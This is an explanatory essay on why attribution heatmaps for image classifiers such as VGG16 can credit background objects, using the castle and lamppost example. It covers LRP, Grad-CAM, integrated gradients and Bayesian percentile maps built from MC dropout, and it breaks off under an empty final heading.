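# Why heatmap explanations of image classifiers can credit incidental background features, and how uncertainty estimates might flag this

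## What a heatmap shows, and what it means for a classifier to depend on an object

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A heatmap scores each pixel or region of the picture for its part in the classifier's output, and people use heatmaps to check what a classification depends on. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a network classified as "castle". The castle and a gas lamppost in front of it are both red, the colour for evidence in favour of the class. The heatmap may be wrong about the network, or the network may actually use lampposts to recognise castles.

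### From pixels to a class score

The network in question was VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels from 1,000 classes. Such a network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network gets as many labels right as it can. For a picture $x$ the last layer delivers one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. A function known as softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

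$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}$$

A class's raw score and its probability can change differently, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score to generate typical images of a class. Heatmaps usually explain the raw score too, so a map for "castle" usually doesn't show how close "palace" or "monastery" came.

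A heatmap gives each pixel a score called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats relevance as a share of the classifier's output, so that the relevances of all pixels add up, at least approximately, to that output. Positive relevance, usually shown in red, counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance, usually shown in blue, counts as evidence against it.

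### How the main methods compute relevance

The oldest of the methods in common use takes the gradient, that is, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes a little:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient heatmap with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The map shows which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most. Because it uses absolute values, it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

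Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's own value restores the sign and changes the question:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this product is a first-order estimate of what the pixel adds to the score compared with a pixel value of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and the product with money. Suppose a model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and somebody puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, because an extra dollar there adds $10 to the total rather than $1.05. The product is larger for the first, which contributes $105,000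 to the total, compared with $10,000 from the second. Both results are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

Gradients have a further weakness: they vanish where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so the gradient gives the only input no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture $x'$ to the actual picture:

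$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The relevances then add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property known as completeness. An input always gets zero relevance if the function does not mathematically depend on it. The drawback is that the relevances depend on the choice of baseline. With an all-black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for object recognition, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any black pixel, so a black lamppost would get zero relevance even if the classifier depended on it.

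Grad-CAM works on a coarser level. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, small grids that record where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. For every feature map they average the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions, use the result as that map's weight, add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

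$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG networks, the heatmap is a 14 by 14 grid of cells, which software then stretches to the size of the picture. A thin post in front of a wall will often share its cells with the wall. Each feature map also gets only one weight, although later layers may treat different places in that map quite differently.

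Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the castle map, goes backwards through the network. It starts with the class score as the relevance of the output unit and hands it down layer by layer. In the basic version, LRP-0, each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units $i$ below it in proportion to what they contributed, which is their activation $x_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ij}$:

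$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{x_i^{(l)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}^{(l)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

The total stays constant from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues stress that many ways of dividing the score satisfy this conservation requirement, including some that make little sense. They define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm. In practice it has several rules, and Bykov and colleagues used different rules for different types of layer for the castle.

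These methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Shrikumar and colleagues, and later Ancona and colleagues, proved that basic LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in a network with ReLU units, provided that each layer's constant terms are included when relevance is divided and the small number that prevents division by zero is negligible. The proof does not cover the mixed rules used for the castle map. In general, the methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to choices such as the baseline or the rule for dividing relevance, and concludes that no method is free of assumptions.

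### A lamppost worth 20 per cent

A very small example shows what a positive relevance does and does not imply. Take a network with a single layer and two inputs, one measuring how much castle a picture contains and the other how much lamppost. The castle input has the value 2 and the weight 1. The lamppost input has the value 1 and the weight 0.5. The castle score is then $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and LRP-0 divides it as follows:

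$$R_{\text{castle}} = \frac{2}{2.5}\times 2.5 = 2.0, \qquad R_{\text{lamppost}} = \frac{0.5}{2.5}\times 2.5 = 0.5$$

The lamppost gets 20% of the relevance. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and the removal of one input at a time all give the same result when the model is linear and the baseline is zero, so this share is not specific to LRP. Only the bare gradient differs here. It gives 1 and 0.5, which raises the lamppost's share to a third.

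Setting the lamppost input to zero lowers the score to 2.0. If the strongest rival class scores 1.0, the decision is still "castle", whereas removing the castle input would lower the score to 0.5 and the rival would win. If the rival scored 2.2 instead, removing the lamppost would be enough to change the decision. The heatmap for "castle" would be the same in both cases, so positive relevance doesn't show whether the decision depends on the object.

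The effect on the probability also depends on how much the lamppost adds to the rival class's score. With only these two classes, if it adds nothing to the rival's score, removing it lowers the probability of "castle" from 82% to 73%. If it adds 0.5 to the rival's score too, removing it lowers both scores by the same amount, and the probability stays at 82%. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed this property of softmax and proposed subtracting from each weight its average over all classes, so that an input that helps every class equally gets no credit.

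A classifier depends on an object if removing or replacing that object, with the rest of the picture unchanged, changes the classifier's output. The toy network's castle score depends on the lamppost, but its decision does not when the rival scores 1.0. Any claim about dependence should therefore specify which output it concerns.

Anyone who claims that a classifier depends on an object should also say what replaces the object when it is removed. Zero is the obvious choice in the toy network, but a photograph has no such neutral value. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture with altered pixels can look unnatural, and that the score may drop because the training data contained nothing like it. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a picture with grey squares of different sizes and got different maps. The main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

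### Three meanings of "important"

Many disagreements about heatmaps are about what "important" means. Bykov and colleagues use it to mean dependence. They write that a part of the network with high relevance should be responsible for the output, so that blocking it greatly affects the prediction. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe this kind of importance as influence on the model's decision in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. In a linear model, the influential features are simply those with non-zero weights, but they do not attempt a precise definition for deep networks.

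The same paper contrasts this with a second sense, in which a feature $X_i$ is important if it is statistically dependent on the label $Y$ in the data. This definition does not involve a model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) takes up the argument that people who hear that a feature is "important" often assume such a relation without saying so.

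Either sense of dependence can hold without the other. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a reliable physiological marker whose normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, which makes its diagnosis more accurate. The model therefore depends on sex even though sex is unrelated to the disease, and a clinician who reads the explanation may wrongly conclude that the two are related.

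Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then explained it with Shapley values, which average what a feature adds to the prediction over all orders of revealing the features. One way of computing these values changes each feature independently of the others, and it correctly gave body mass index zero credit, because body mass index was not an input to the model. Another fills in the unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones, and it gave body mass index credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, depending on the purpose. To learn about a mechanism in the world, such as which genes affect the response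 to a drug, one may want credit to spread over correlated features. To explain a particular model, one wants the first method, which is "true to the model". The lamppost question is about a particular model, VGG16, which may not use lampposts even if they appear unusually often in photographs of castles.

The remaining sense of importance is a reader's judgement of whether the red areas of the map belong to the class. This sense is the easiest to apply and the weakest as evidence. Ancona and colleagues warn that it favours methods whose maps match expectations over methods that reflect the network. They compared two maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, which looks convincing because a zero is the digit with nothing in the middle. Removing one pixel at a time gave a more scattered map. But when they deleted pixels in the order each map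 ranked them, the scattered map did better at first, and integrated gradients overtook it only after about 20 pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues make a related point about tests that measure how much relevance falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Their method also highlighted the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and they did not treat this as a mistake, because an object's setting may well contribute to the prediction.

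A heatmap that highlights a lamppost as evidence for "castle" looks wrong in this last sense. To tell whether it is wrong about what the classifier depends on, we have to examine the network.

### What a highlighted lamppost could mean

The lamppost is an incidental feature, something in the picture other than the labelled object. Positive relevance on such a feature has four possible interpretations.

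| Reading | Castle score without the lamppost | Relation between lampposts and the label in the training data | Is the heatmap wrong about the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the method | Unchanged | Any | Yes |
| Weak real contribution | Slightly lower, same decision | Usually some | No, but it is easy to read too much into it |
| Strong spurious feature | Much lower, decision may change | Yes | No, the fault lies with the classifier |
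| Suppressor variable | Changed | None by itself | No, but the lamppost is not evidence of a castle |

The artefact is a false positive attribution, meaning positive relevance for a feature on which the classifier does not depend. At least some heatmap methods certainly produce these. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that has no access to roughly the lowest quarter of the image, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. The castle map came from LRP, so their result shows that a heatmap can make this error but does not settle whether the castle map does. Outside such specially constructed cases, there is rarely a known answer to compare a heatmap with. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, note that in practice nobody knows exactly how important each feature is to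 a model.

The 2.5-score example shows a weak but real contribution. A network that adds up evidence from thousands of small patterns will pick up a little from many places, and a method that divides up the whole score has to assign these small amounts to parts of the image. In that case the heatmap is accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer from the red colour that the network needs the lamppost.

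A spurious feature is one that correlates with a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) recalls a case in which watermarks on images correlated with a label, which heatmaps helped researchers discover. If most of the castles in ImageNet had stood in old towns with gas lighting, a network could have learned to use lampposts to identify castles. It would still be accurate on similar photographs, but it would do worse on castles in open country. If a heatmap highlights a lamppost for this reason, "correcting" the heatmap to leave the lamppost out would hide a defect in the network.

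The suppressor is the least intuitive of the four. It has no relation to the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature, as the patient's sex did in the medical example. Haufe and colleagues mention that objects in front of the labelled object could be suppressors in images, but they do not demonstrate this for any photograph. A lamppost that covers part of a castle wall fits their description.

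Removing the lamppost and running the network again can separate an artefact from the other three readings. This test cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a suppressor, because the score changes in both cases. Distinguishing them requires checking the training pictures to see whether lampposts and castles tend to appear together.

### Uncertainty about the weights

All of this takes the weights of the network as given. But a finite set of training photographs does not single out one set of weights. Other weights would fit the same photographs about as well, and some of them might treat the lamppost differently. Bayesian statistics expresses this with a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights $W$ in the light of the training data $D$:

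$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{\int p(D \mid W)\,p(W)\,dW}$$

$p(W)$ is how plausible the weights were before training, and $p(D \mid W)$ measures how well they account for the labels. A posterior sample is one set of weights drawn from the posterior distribution. Each sample defines a complete network with its own castle score and heatmap, so a hundred samples give a hundred heatmaps of the same photograph.

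In the toy network, suppose five samples give the lamppost weights of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, while the castle's weight stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The lamppost's relevance then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and changes sign, while the castle's stays between 1.8 and 2.2. A cautious reader would trust the credit for the castle more, although each of the five lamppost values is exactly right for its own network.

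Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, because the integral runs over all its weights at once. Researchers approximate it instead, and the method that needs the least computation is MC dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step. It normally stops when training ends, but MC dropout leaves it on, so each run of the same picture goes through a slightly different network and acts as an approximate posterior sample. This requires no retraining, but it works only for networks trained with dropout, and it affects only the layers that used it. Bykov and colleagues used this method for the castle photograph.

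The Laplace approximation measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. It then centers a bell-shaped distribution on those values, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes, and draws samples of the weights from it.

An ensemble takes more work because it requires training the same type of network several times, from different random starting weights, and treating the finished networks as the samples. But its members can arrive at quite different solutions. This matters because, as Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, each of which can be thought of as a typical prediction strategy. The Laplace approximation stays around a single peak, and MC dropout likewise produces variants of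 one trained network. For the castle photograph, these two methods show how close variants of this particular VGG16 treat the lamppost, while an ensemble shows how other networks trained on the same pictures treat it.

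## The castle and the lamppost: the case that raised the question

Bykov and colleagues opened their 2020 paper with the castle photograph to introduce Bayesian LRP, or B-LRP. They knew of no earlier work that measured how uncertain a neural network's explanation is, and they warned that blind belief in explanations can lead to unwarranted trust. They proposed explaining the same classification many times with slightly different network weights to see which parts of the heatmap stay the same.

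### A hundred heatmaps of one photograph

The procedure works with an ordinary trained network:

1. Take a VGG16 that somebody has already trained on ImageNet.
2. Switch dropout on, as MC dropout requires.
3. Run the photograph 100 times to get 100 posterior samples, with weights $W_1$ to $W_{100}$.
4. Compute an LRP heatmap $R(x; W_m)$ for each sample.
5. At every pixel, sort the 100 relevances and keep the value at a chosen percentile $\alpha$.

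In symbols, the result is

$$\text{B-LRP}_\alpha(x) = \mathcal{P}_\alpha\big(\{R(x;W_1),\dots,R(x;W_{100})\}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_\alpha$ picks the percentile separately for each pixel. For the castle, Bykov and colleagues computed the heatmaps with LRP-CMP, a mixture of LRP rules that they took from *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019).

With 100 samples, the 5th percentile is roughly the fifth-lowest relevance at a pixel. If it is positive, so are the 95 or so values above it, which Bykov and colleagues take as strong evidence that the pixel is relevant. A positive 95th percentile is much weaker evidence, because five or six positive samples out of 100 are enough to produce it. In their 2021 follow-up, they named the low-percentile map the intersection and the high-percentile map the union.

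The figure of 95% is approximate. If the true share of negative samples at some pixel is 5%, a batch of 100 will usually contain one to nine of them. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for coarse percentiles but expected the 1st percentile to need more, and each extra sample requires computing another heatmap.

Because the method treats every pixel separately, a percentile heatmap usually isn't the heatmap of any one network. Suppose half the sampled networks recognise the castle only by its towers and the other half only by its walls. The towers and the walls then each have zero relevance in half the samples, so the 5th percentile is zero for both, although every network depends on one of them. The intersection map shows what nearly all samples have in common, so it can miss features that many of them use.

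### From red to blue

In the standard LRP heatmap, the castle, the lamppost and a car are all red. In the 5th-percentile map, only the castle is still red, and the lamppost is blue. Bykov and colleagues also show the 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The objects outside the castle change from red at the 95th percentile to blue at the 5th, so their relevance crosses zero. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the relevance of those pixels is uncertain.

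In an ordinary heatmap, blue means evidence against the class. In the 5th-percentile map, the blue on the lamppost means only that at least five or so of the 100 samples gave it negative relevance. The red in the 95th-percentile map means that at least five or so gave it positive relevance. So between about 5% and 95% of the samples gave the lamppost positive relevance, which marks it as evidence for "castle".

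Bykov and colleagues describe the median (50th percentile) map as highly similar to the standard LRP map, which gave the lamppost positive relevance. If that similarity extends to the lamppost's pixels, LRP assigned them positive relevance for "castle" in at least half of the sampled networks. Bykov and colleagues report no numbers for the lamppost itself.

The strength of the colours doesn't show how large positive and negative relevances are compared with each other either, because Bykov and colleagues scaled each map separately, dividing positive relevances by the largest positive value and negative ones by the size of the most negative value. A change from red to blue does mark a change of sign, but a deep blue need not mean a large negative value. If the strongest positive relevance in a map were 0.1 and the strongest negative one −0.001, the first would appear as full red and the second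 as full blue.

The two-input toy network shows how a lamppost can turn blue without any error in the heatmaps. Its five posterior samples gave the lamppost relevances from −0.1 to 1.1. With so few samples, the lowest value serves as the 5th percentile and the highest as the 95th, so the lamppost would be blue in one map and red in the other. Both colors are accurate, because removing the lamppost lowers the castle score in four of the five sampled networks and raises it slightly in the fifth. The average relevance is 0.5, the same as in the original network.

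The average has a clear meaning that the 5th percentile lacks. Suppose we average the castle scores of all the sampled networks and then explain this average score. For basic LRP, which equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks, the resulting heatmap is simply the average of the individual heatmaps:

$$x \odot \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_W\big[f_W(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_W\big[x \odot \nabla_x f_W(x)\big]$$

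$f_W$ is the class score of a network with weights $W$, $\mathbb{E}_W$ is the average over the posterior, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The equation holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Bykov and colleagues prove it for LRP-0, gradients and integrated gradients in the 2025 journal version of the follow-up. (The 2020 paper gave the gradient-times-input formula for LRP-γ, a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, but it is the formula for LRP-0.) Nothing similar holds for percentiles, so a feature can contribute substantially to the average prediction and still be blue in the 5th-percentile map. The proof doesn't cover the mixed rules used for the castle heatmap, so even the average is only an approximate guide for that picture.

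### The pixel-flipping test

Bykov and colleagues tested their heatmaps by changing individual pixels in pictures rather than whole objects. The test, known as pixel-flipping, ranks a picture's pixels from most to least relevant according to a heatmap. It then overwrites them in that order with random values and records the network's score for the true class after each step. If the heatmap has found the pixels the network depends on most, the score should fall quickly.

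They ran the test on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 300 ImageNet photographs from ten randomly chosen classes, one of which was "castle". The digit classifier was a small convolutional network with two dropout layers that classified 99.1% of test digits correctly. For the photographs, they used the pretrained VGG16 again.

On the digits, the 5th- and 25th-percentile maps found the most relevant pixels more accurately than standard LRP did. The 5th percentile kept its advantage until about 12% of the pixels had been removed, or about 120 of the 1,024 in each picture. It was also better than standard LRP at finding the most relevant pixels in the photographs. The median performed much like standard LRP. Bykov and colleagues infer that a standard heatmap is noisy enough to rank some less relevant pixels above the most relevant ones.

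This result is the paper's best evidence that agreement between samples is related to what the network depends on, because the test measures the network's output rather than whether the red areas look sensible. But on the digits, the cautious maps were less sensitive than standard LRP to moderately relevant pixels, which affect the score but are not among the most important. A lamppost that contributes weakly to the castle score would fall into this group. The result is therefore a reason to trust areas that stay red at the 5th percentile, but a much weaker reason to dismiss areas that turn blue.

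The test also used a different kind of heatmap from the castle example. For pixel-flipping, Bykov and colleagues replaced LRP-CMP with LRP-ε, which adds a small number ε to the denominator of the LRP-0 rule:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{x_i^{(l)} w_{ij}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i'} x_{i'}^{(l)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

They set ε to $10^{-9}$, which makes the rule practically the same as LRP-0. So the curves show that taking a low percentile improves LRP-0 heatmaps in one respect, but not whether it also improves the LRP-CMP heatmaps, in which the lamppost turned blue.

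The choice of replacement values can also affect the result. In a 2022 master's thesis at TU Berlin, *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino compared two ways of filling in 8-by-8-pixel patches of a castle photograph. With random values, the score curves did not behave as they should when the order of removal changed. Inpainting, which reconstructs a patch from its surroundings, kept the picture more natural and gave better results. This comparison used only one photograph. Bykov and colleagues averaged over hundreds and used the same replacement for every heatmap they compared, so I expect their ranking of the heatmaps to be more reliable than the exact points where the curves cross.

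### The missing removal test

Bykov and colleagues write that standard LRP "correctly determines the castle as relevant" but gives additional relevance to the lamppost. The wording suggests that the credit for the lamppost is a mistake. To show this, they would have had to remove the lamppost from the photograph, fill the gap with plausible wall and sky, and find that VGG16's castle score stayed the same. They report no such test. They infer that the lamppost doesn't matter from the 5th-percentile heatmap, which is produced by the method under examination.

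Once somebody had edited the picture, the test would have needed only one more run of the network, whereas B-LRP needs 100 heatmaps. Running the edited picture through the 100 sampled networks as well would have been more informative. If the castle score fell in the samples that gave the lamppost positive relevance and rose in those that gave it negative relevance, the heatmaps would be accurate and the networks would really differ. If the score barely moved in any of them, the variation would come from the explanation method.

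Bykov and colleagues waver between these two possibilities. In a passage on tissue images, they write that less strict percentiles allow more uncertainty and therefore errors in the explanation, treating uncertain relevance as likely to be wrong. Elsewhere they describe the network as having "multiple prediction strategies" that differ in importance, and give the lamppost as their example. The network actually uses such a strategy, at least with some of its plausible weights. On this reading, standard LRP was right to highlight the lamppost, and the 5th percentile hides it because the strategy is not common to nearly all the samples.

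The other reason to think the lamppost's relevance is a mistake is that a lamppost is not part of a castle, but this is inconclusive because pixels outside the labelled object can matter to a classifier. In *Tutorial*, a guide to programming LRP, Montavon (2016) shows a heatmap of a handwritten 3 with two red bars on the empty background beside the digit. Ink in those places would probably turn the 3 into an 8, so the empty background there is good evidence for a 3. The lamppost may not be evidence of this kind.

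### A castle photograph under other settings

Montavon's guide also explains the class "castle" for a street photograph, using a pretrained VGG16. The picture may be the same as the one in the 2020 paper, although neither work says so. The scores show how such a decision can come about:

| Class | Score |
|---|---|
| Castle | 11.0 |
| Church | 9.5 |
| Monastery | 9.4 |
| Bell cote | 9.0 |
| Cinema | 8.0 |
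| Analog clock | 7.1 |
| Street sign | 7.1 |
| Traffic light | 7.1 |

The score for "castle" is about 1.5 points higher than the score for "church", a lead equal to 14% of the castle score. An object could therefore contribute several per cent of the castle score without affecting the label, and a removal test based only on the label would miss that contribution.

In Montavon's heatmap, the outline of the castle is red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue. The heatmap came from one network with dropout off, so a street sign can be blue without any averaging or percentiles. The network also gave fairly high scores to "street sign" and "traffic light", which suggests it had detected the street furniture as such.

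Bermúdez Schettino used the photograph from Montavon's guide and varied the LRP settings while keeping the network fixed. In heatmaps that used the same rule in every layer, the relevance of the lamp post in the photograph changed visibly when ε reached 1.0. Most other differences between values of ε were negligible.

The LRP-ε formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit passes a relevance of 1 to two inputs whose contributions are 3 and −2.9. The contributions add up to only 0.1, so LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 30 and −29. With ε set to 1, the denominator becomes 1.1, and the relevances shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, although the network and its castle score are unchanged. When large contributions nearly cancel, the choice of ε can determine how strongly a region appears in the heatmap.

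B-LRP varies the weights but keeps the LRP rule fixed, so the spread of its 100 heatmaps does not reflect the choice of rule. If a rule exaggerates the lamppost in the same way in every sample, the lamppost will look certain. The thesis shows that a lamppost's relevance in such a photograph can depend on a setting of the explanation method that is unrelated to the classifier. It doesn't show that such exaggeration occurred in the 2020 heatmaps, which used a mixture of rules.

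### The case after 2020

The 2025 journal version of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* omits the castle. Its main ImageNet figure instead shows pictures from the classes "tiger cat", "llama" and "lemon", again with VGG16, MC dropout and LRP-CMP. Bykov and colleagues give no reason for the change. They still present the method as a way to help distinguish a network's systematic behaviour from artefacts of the explanation, but their main example is now the watermark, whose relevance stays positive in nearly all samples.

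Bykov and colleagues also drop pixel-flipping. They argue that such tests suit a single explanation per prediction and are hard to apply to a whole distribution of explanations. Instead, they measure how well the relevance matches the outline of the labelled object, so any credit for a lamppost beside a castle lowers the score, even if the network depends on the lamppost.

Their claims are also more careful than in 2020. They write that they do not claim to identify the network's true modes of decision, and that their conclusions depend on how they approximate the posterior, for example with MC dropout.

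## Theory: how credit can reach pixels that do not affect the output

Bykov and colleagues did not remove the lamppost from the castle photograph, so it is unclear whether its relevance is an artefact. Under the formulas behind the common methods, such an artefact can arise in several ways. Some methods credit parts of a picture that the network doesn't use at all. Others give credit for something true about the network that a removal test would miss.

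### One weight for a whole feature map

Because Grad-CAM uses one average weight for a whole feature map, it can credit places that do not affect the output. Suppose a feature map responds to vertical edges and has only two cells, one on a castle tower and one on a lamppost, both with the value 2. The last layer multiplies the tower cell by 1 and the lamppost cell by 0, so the lamppost adds nothing to the castle score of 2. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives each cell a relevance of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The lamppost gets half the credit because it activates the same edge detector as the tower.

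Grad-CAM can even get the sign of a feature's relevance wrong. If the last layer multiplies the lamppost cell by −0.5, the lamppost lowers the castle score by 1. The average weight is still positive, at 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives the lamppost a relevance of +0.5, the same as the tower.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a general version of this for a small network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window) and one linear layer. They set to zero all the weights through which the linear layer would read the lower half of the pooled feature maps. They drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ has a lower bound:

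$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the cell, $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, and $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black. It doesn't depend on where the cell is, so it is the same whether or not the linear layer can read the cell.

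Although the expected value is positive, a given cell in the unread half is dark in about half of the random draws. In this network each feature map's weight is an average of random numbers with mean zero, so the weighted sum at any active cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive. Another limitation is that the theorem describes networks before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify this by citing research in which trained networks stay close to their initial weights under certain conditions, and they found the same fault in a trained network with part of its view blocked.

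Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already traced the problem to the averaging step. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies every cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$L^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the two-cell example, this gives the tower 2 and the lamppost 0. In the version with the negative weight, the lamppost gets −1. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single fully connected layer. In these networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant, and the gradient at each cell is its weight. Each cell's relevance is therefore the amount it adds to the score, and a cell that the last layer ignores gets zero.

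The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16, which has three. It does cover ResNets, another common type, but for these HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM. A ResNet averages each feature map over all positions before its last layer, which gives each of its cells the same weight.

HiResCAM can also make the opposite error, leaving pixels blank that do affect the output, because its guarantee applies to cells and not pixels. Each cell draws on a large patch of the picture. In the partly blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, 24% of the picture could not affect the output, but HiResCAM left 61% of it blank. Many of the blank pixels affected the output through cells higher up whose patches included them.

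A less accurate map can look better. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map for each of 250 combinations of photograph and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object, although HiResCAM was exact for the network used. For one picture of a potted plant, Grad-CAM hid the contribution of the surroundings, which HiResCAM showed, and so gave the impression that the network had used only the plant. On chest scans Grad-CAM did the opposite, highlighting the heart and the body wall for two lung findings where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

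### Two objects, either of which would do

Removal tests and heatmaps can also disagree when two objects supply the same evidence. Let the castle score be

$$S = \min(1,\ \text{castle} + \text{lamppost})$$

with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated gradients starts with both inputs at zero and raises them together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, they add up to $2\alpha$. The score rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and stays at 1 from then on, so the gradient for the lamppost is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second:

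$$R_{\text{lamppost}} = 1 \times \left(\int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

The castle gets 0.5 too. Yet the score stays at 1 if we remove just the lamppost or just the castle, and falls to 0 only if we remove both.

The network needs at least one of the two objects, but removing either one alone does not change its output. If dependence is tested by removing one object at a time, the network depends on neither, and both credits count as false positives, including the castle's. When evidence is redundant, a removal test has to remove objects together as well as one at a time. Shapley values do something similar by averaging over the orders in which the objects can be added. The castle adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its average credit is 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. The plain gradient gives neither object any credit,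 because small changes to either no longer change the score. Sarpong and Commey note that integrated gradients can miss features for the same reason if the calculation uses too few steps.

The example becomes more like the castle photograph if the lamppost is weaker. With the castle at 1 and the lamppost at 0.5, integrated gradients gives the castle two thirds of the credit and the lamppost one third. Removing the castle lowers the score to 0.5, while removing the lamppost still changes nothing. The lamppost gets credit because it would raise the score if the castle were fainter or absent. Integrated gradients guarantees zero relevance only for inputs that the function never depends on, and this function depends on the lamppost in other pictures.

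Max pooling, which VGG16 uses, can have a similar effect. Only the largest value in each window reaches the next layer, and gradients assign all the credit to that value. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) tests a version of LRP that does the same. Suppose a lamppost stands directly in front of a castle, and its edge produces a value of 1.0 while the castle wall right beside it produces 0.9. The lamppost gets all the credit for that window, even though the window would still pass on 0.9 without it.

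### Maps that hardly change with the class

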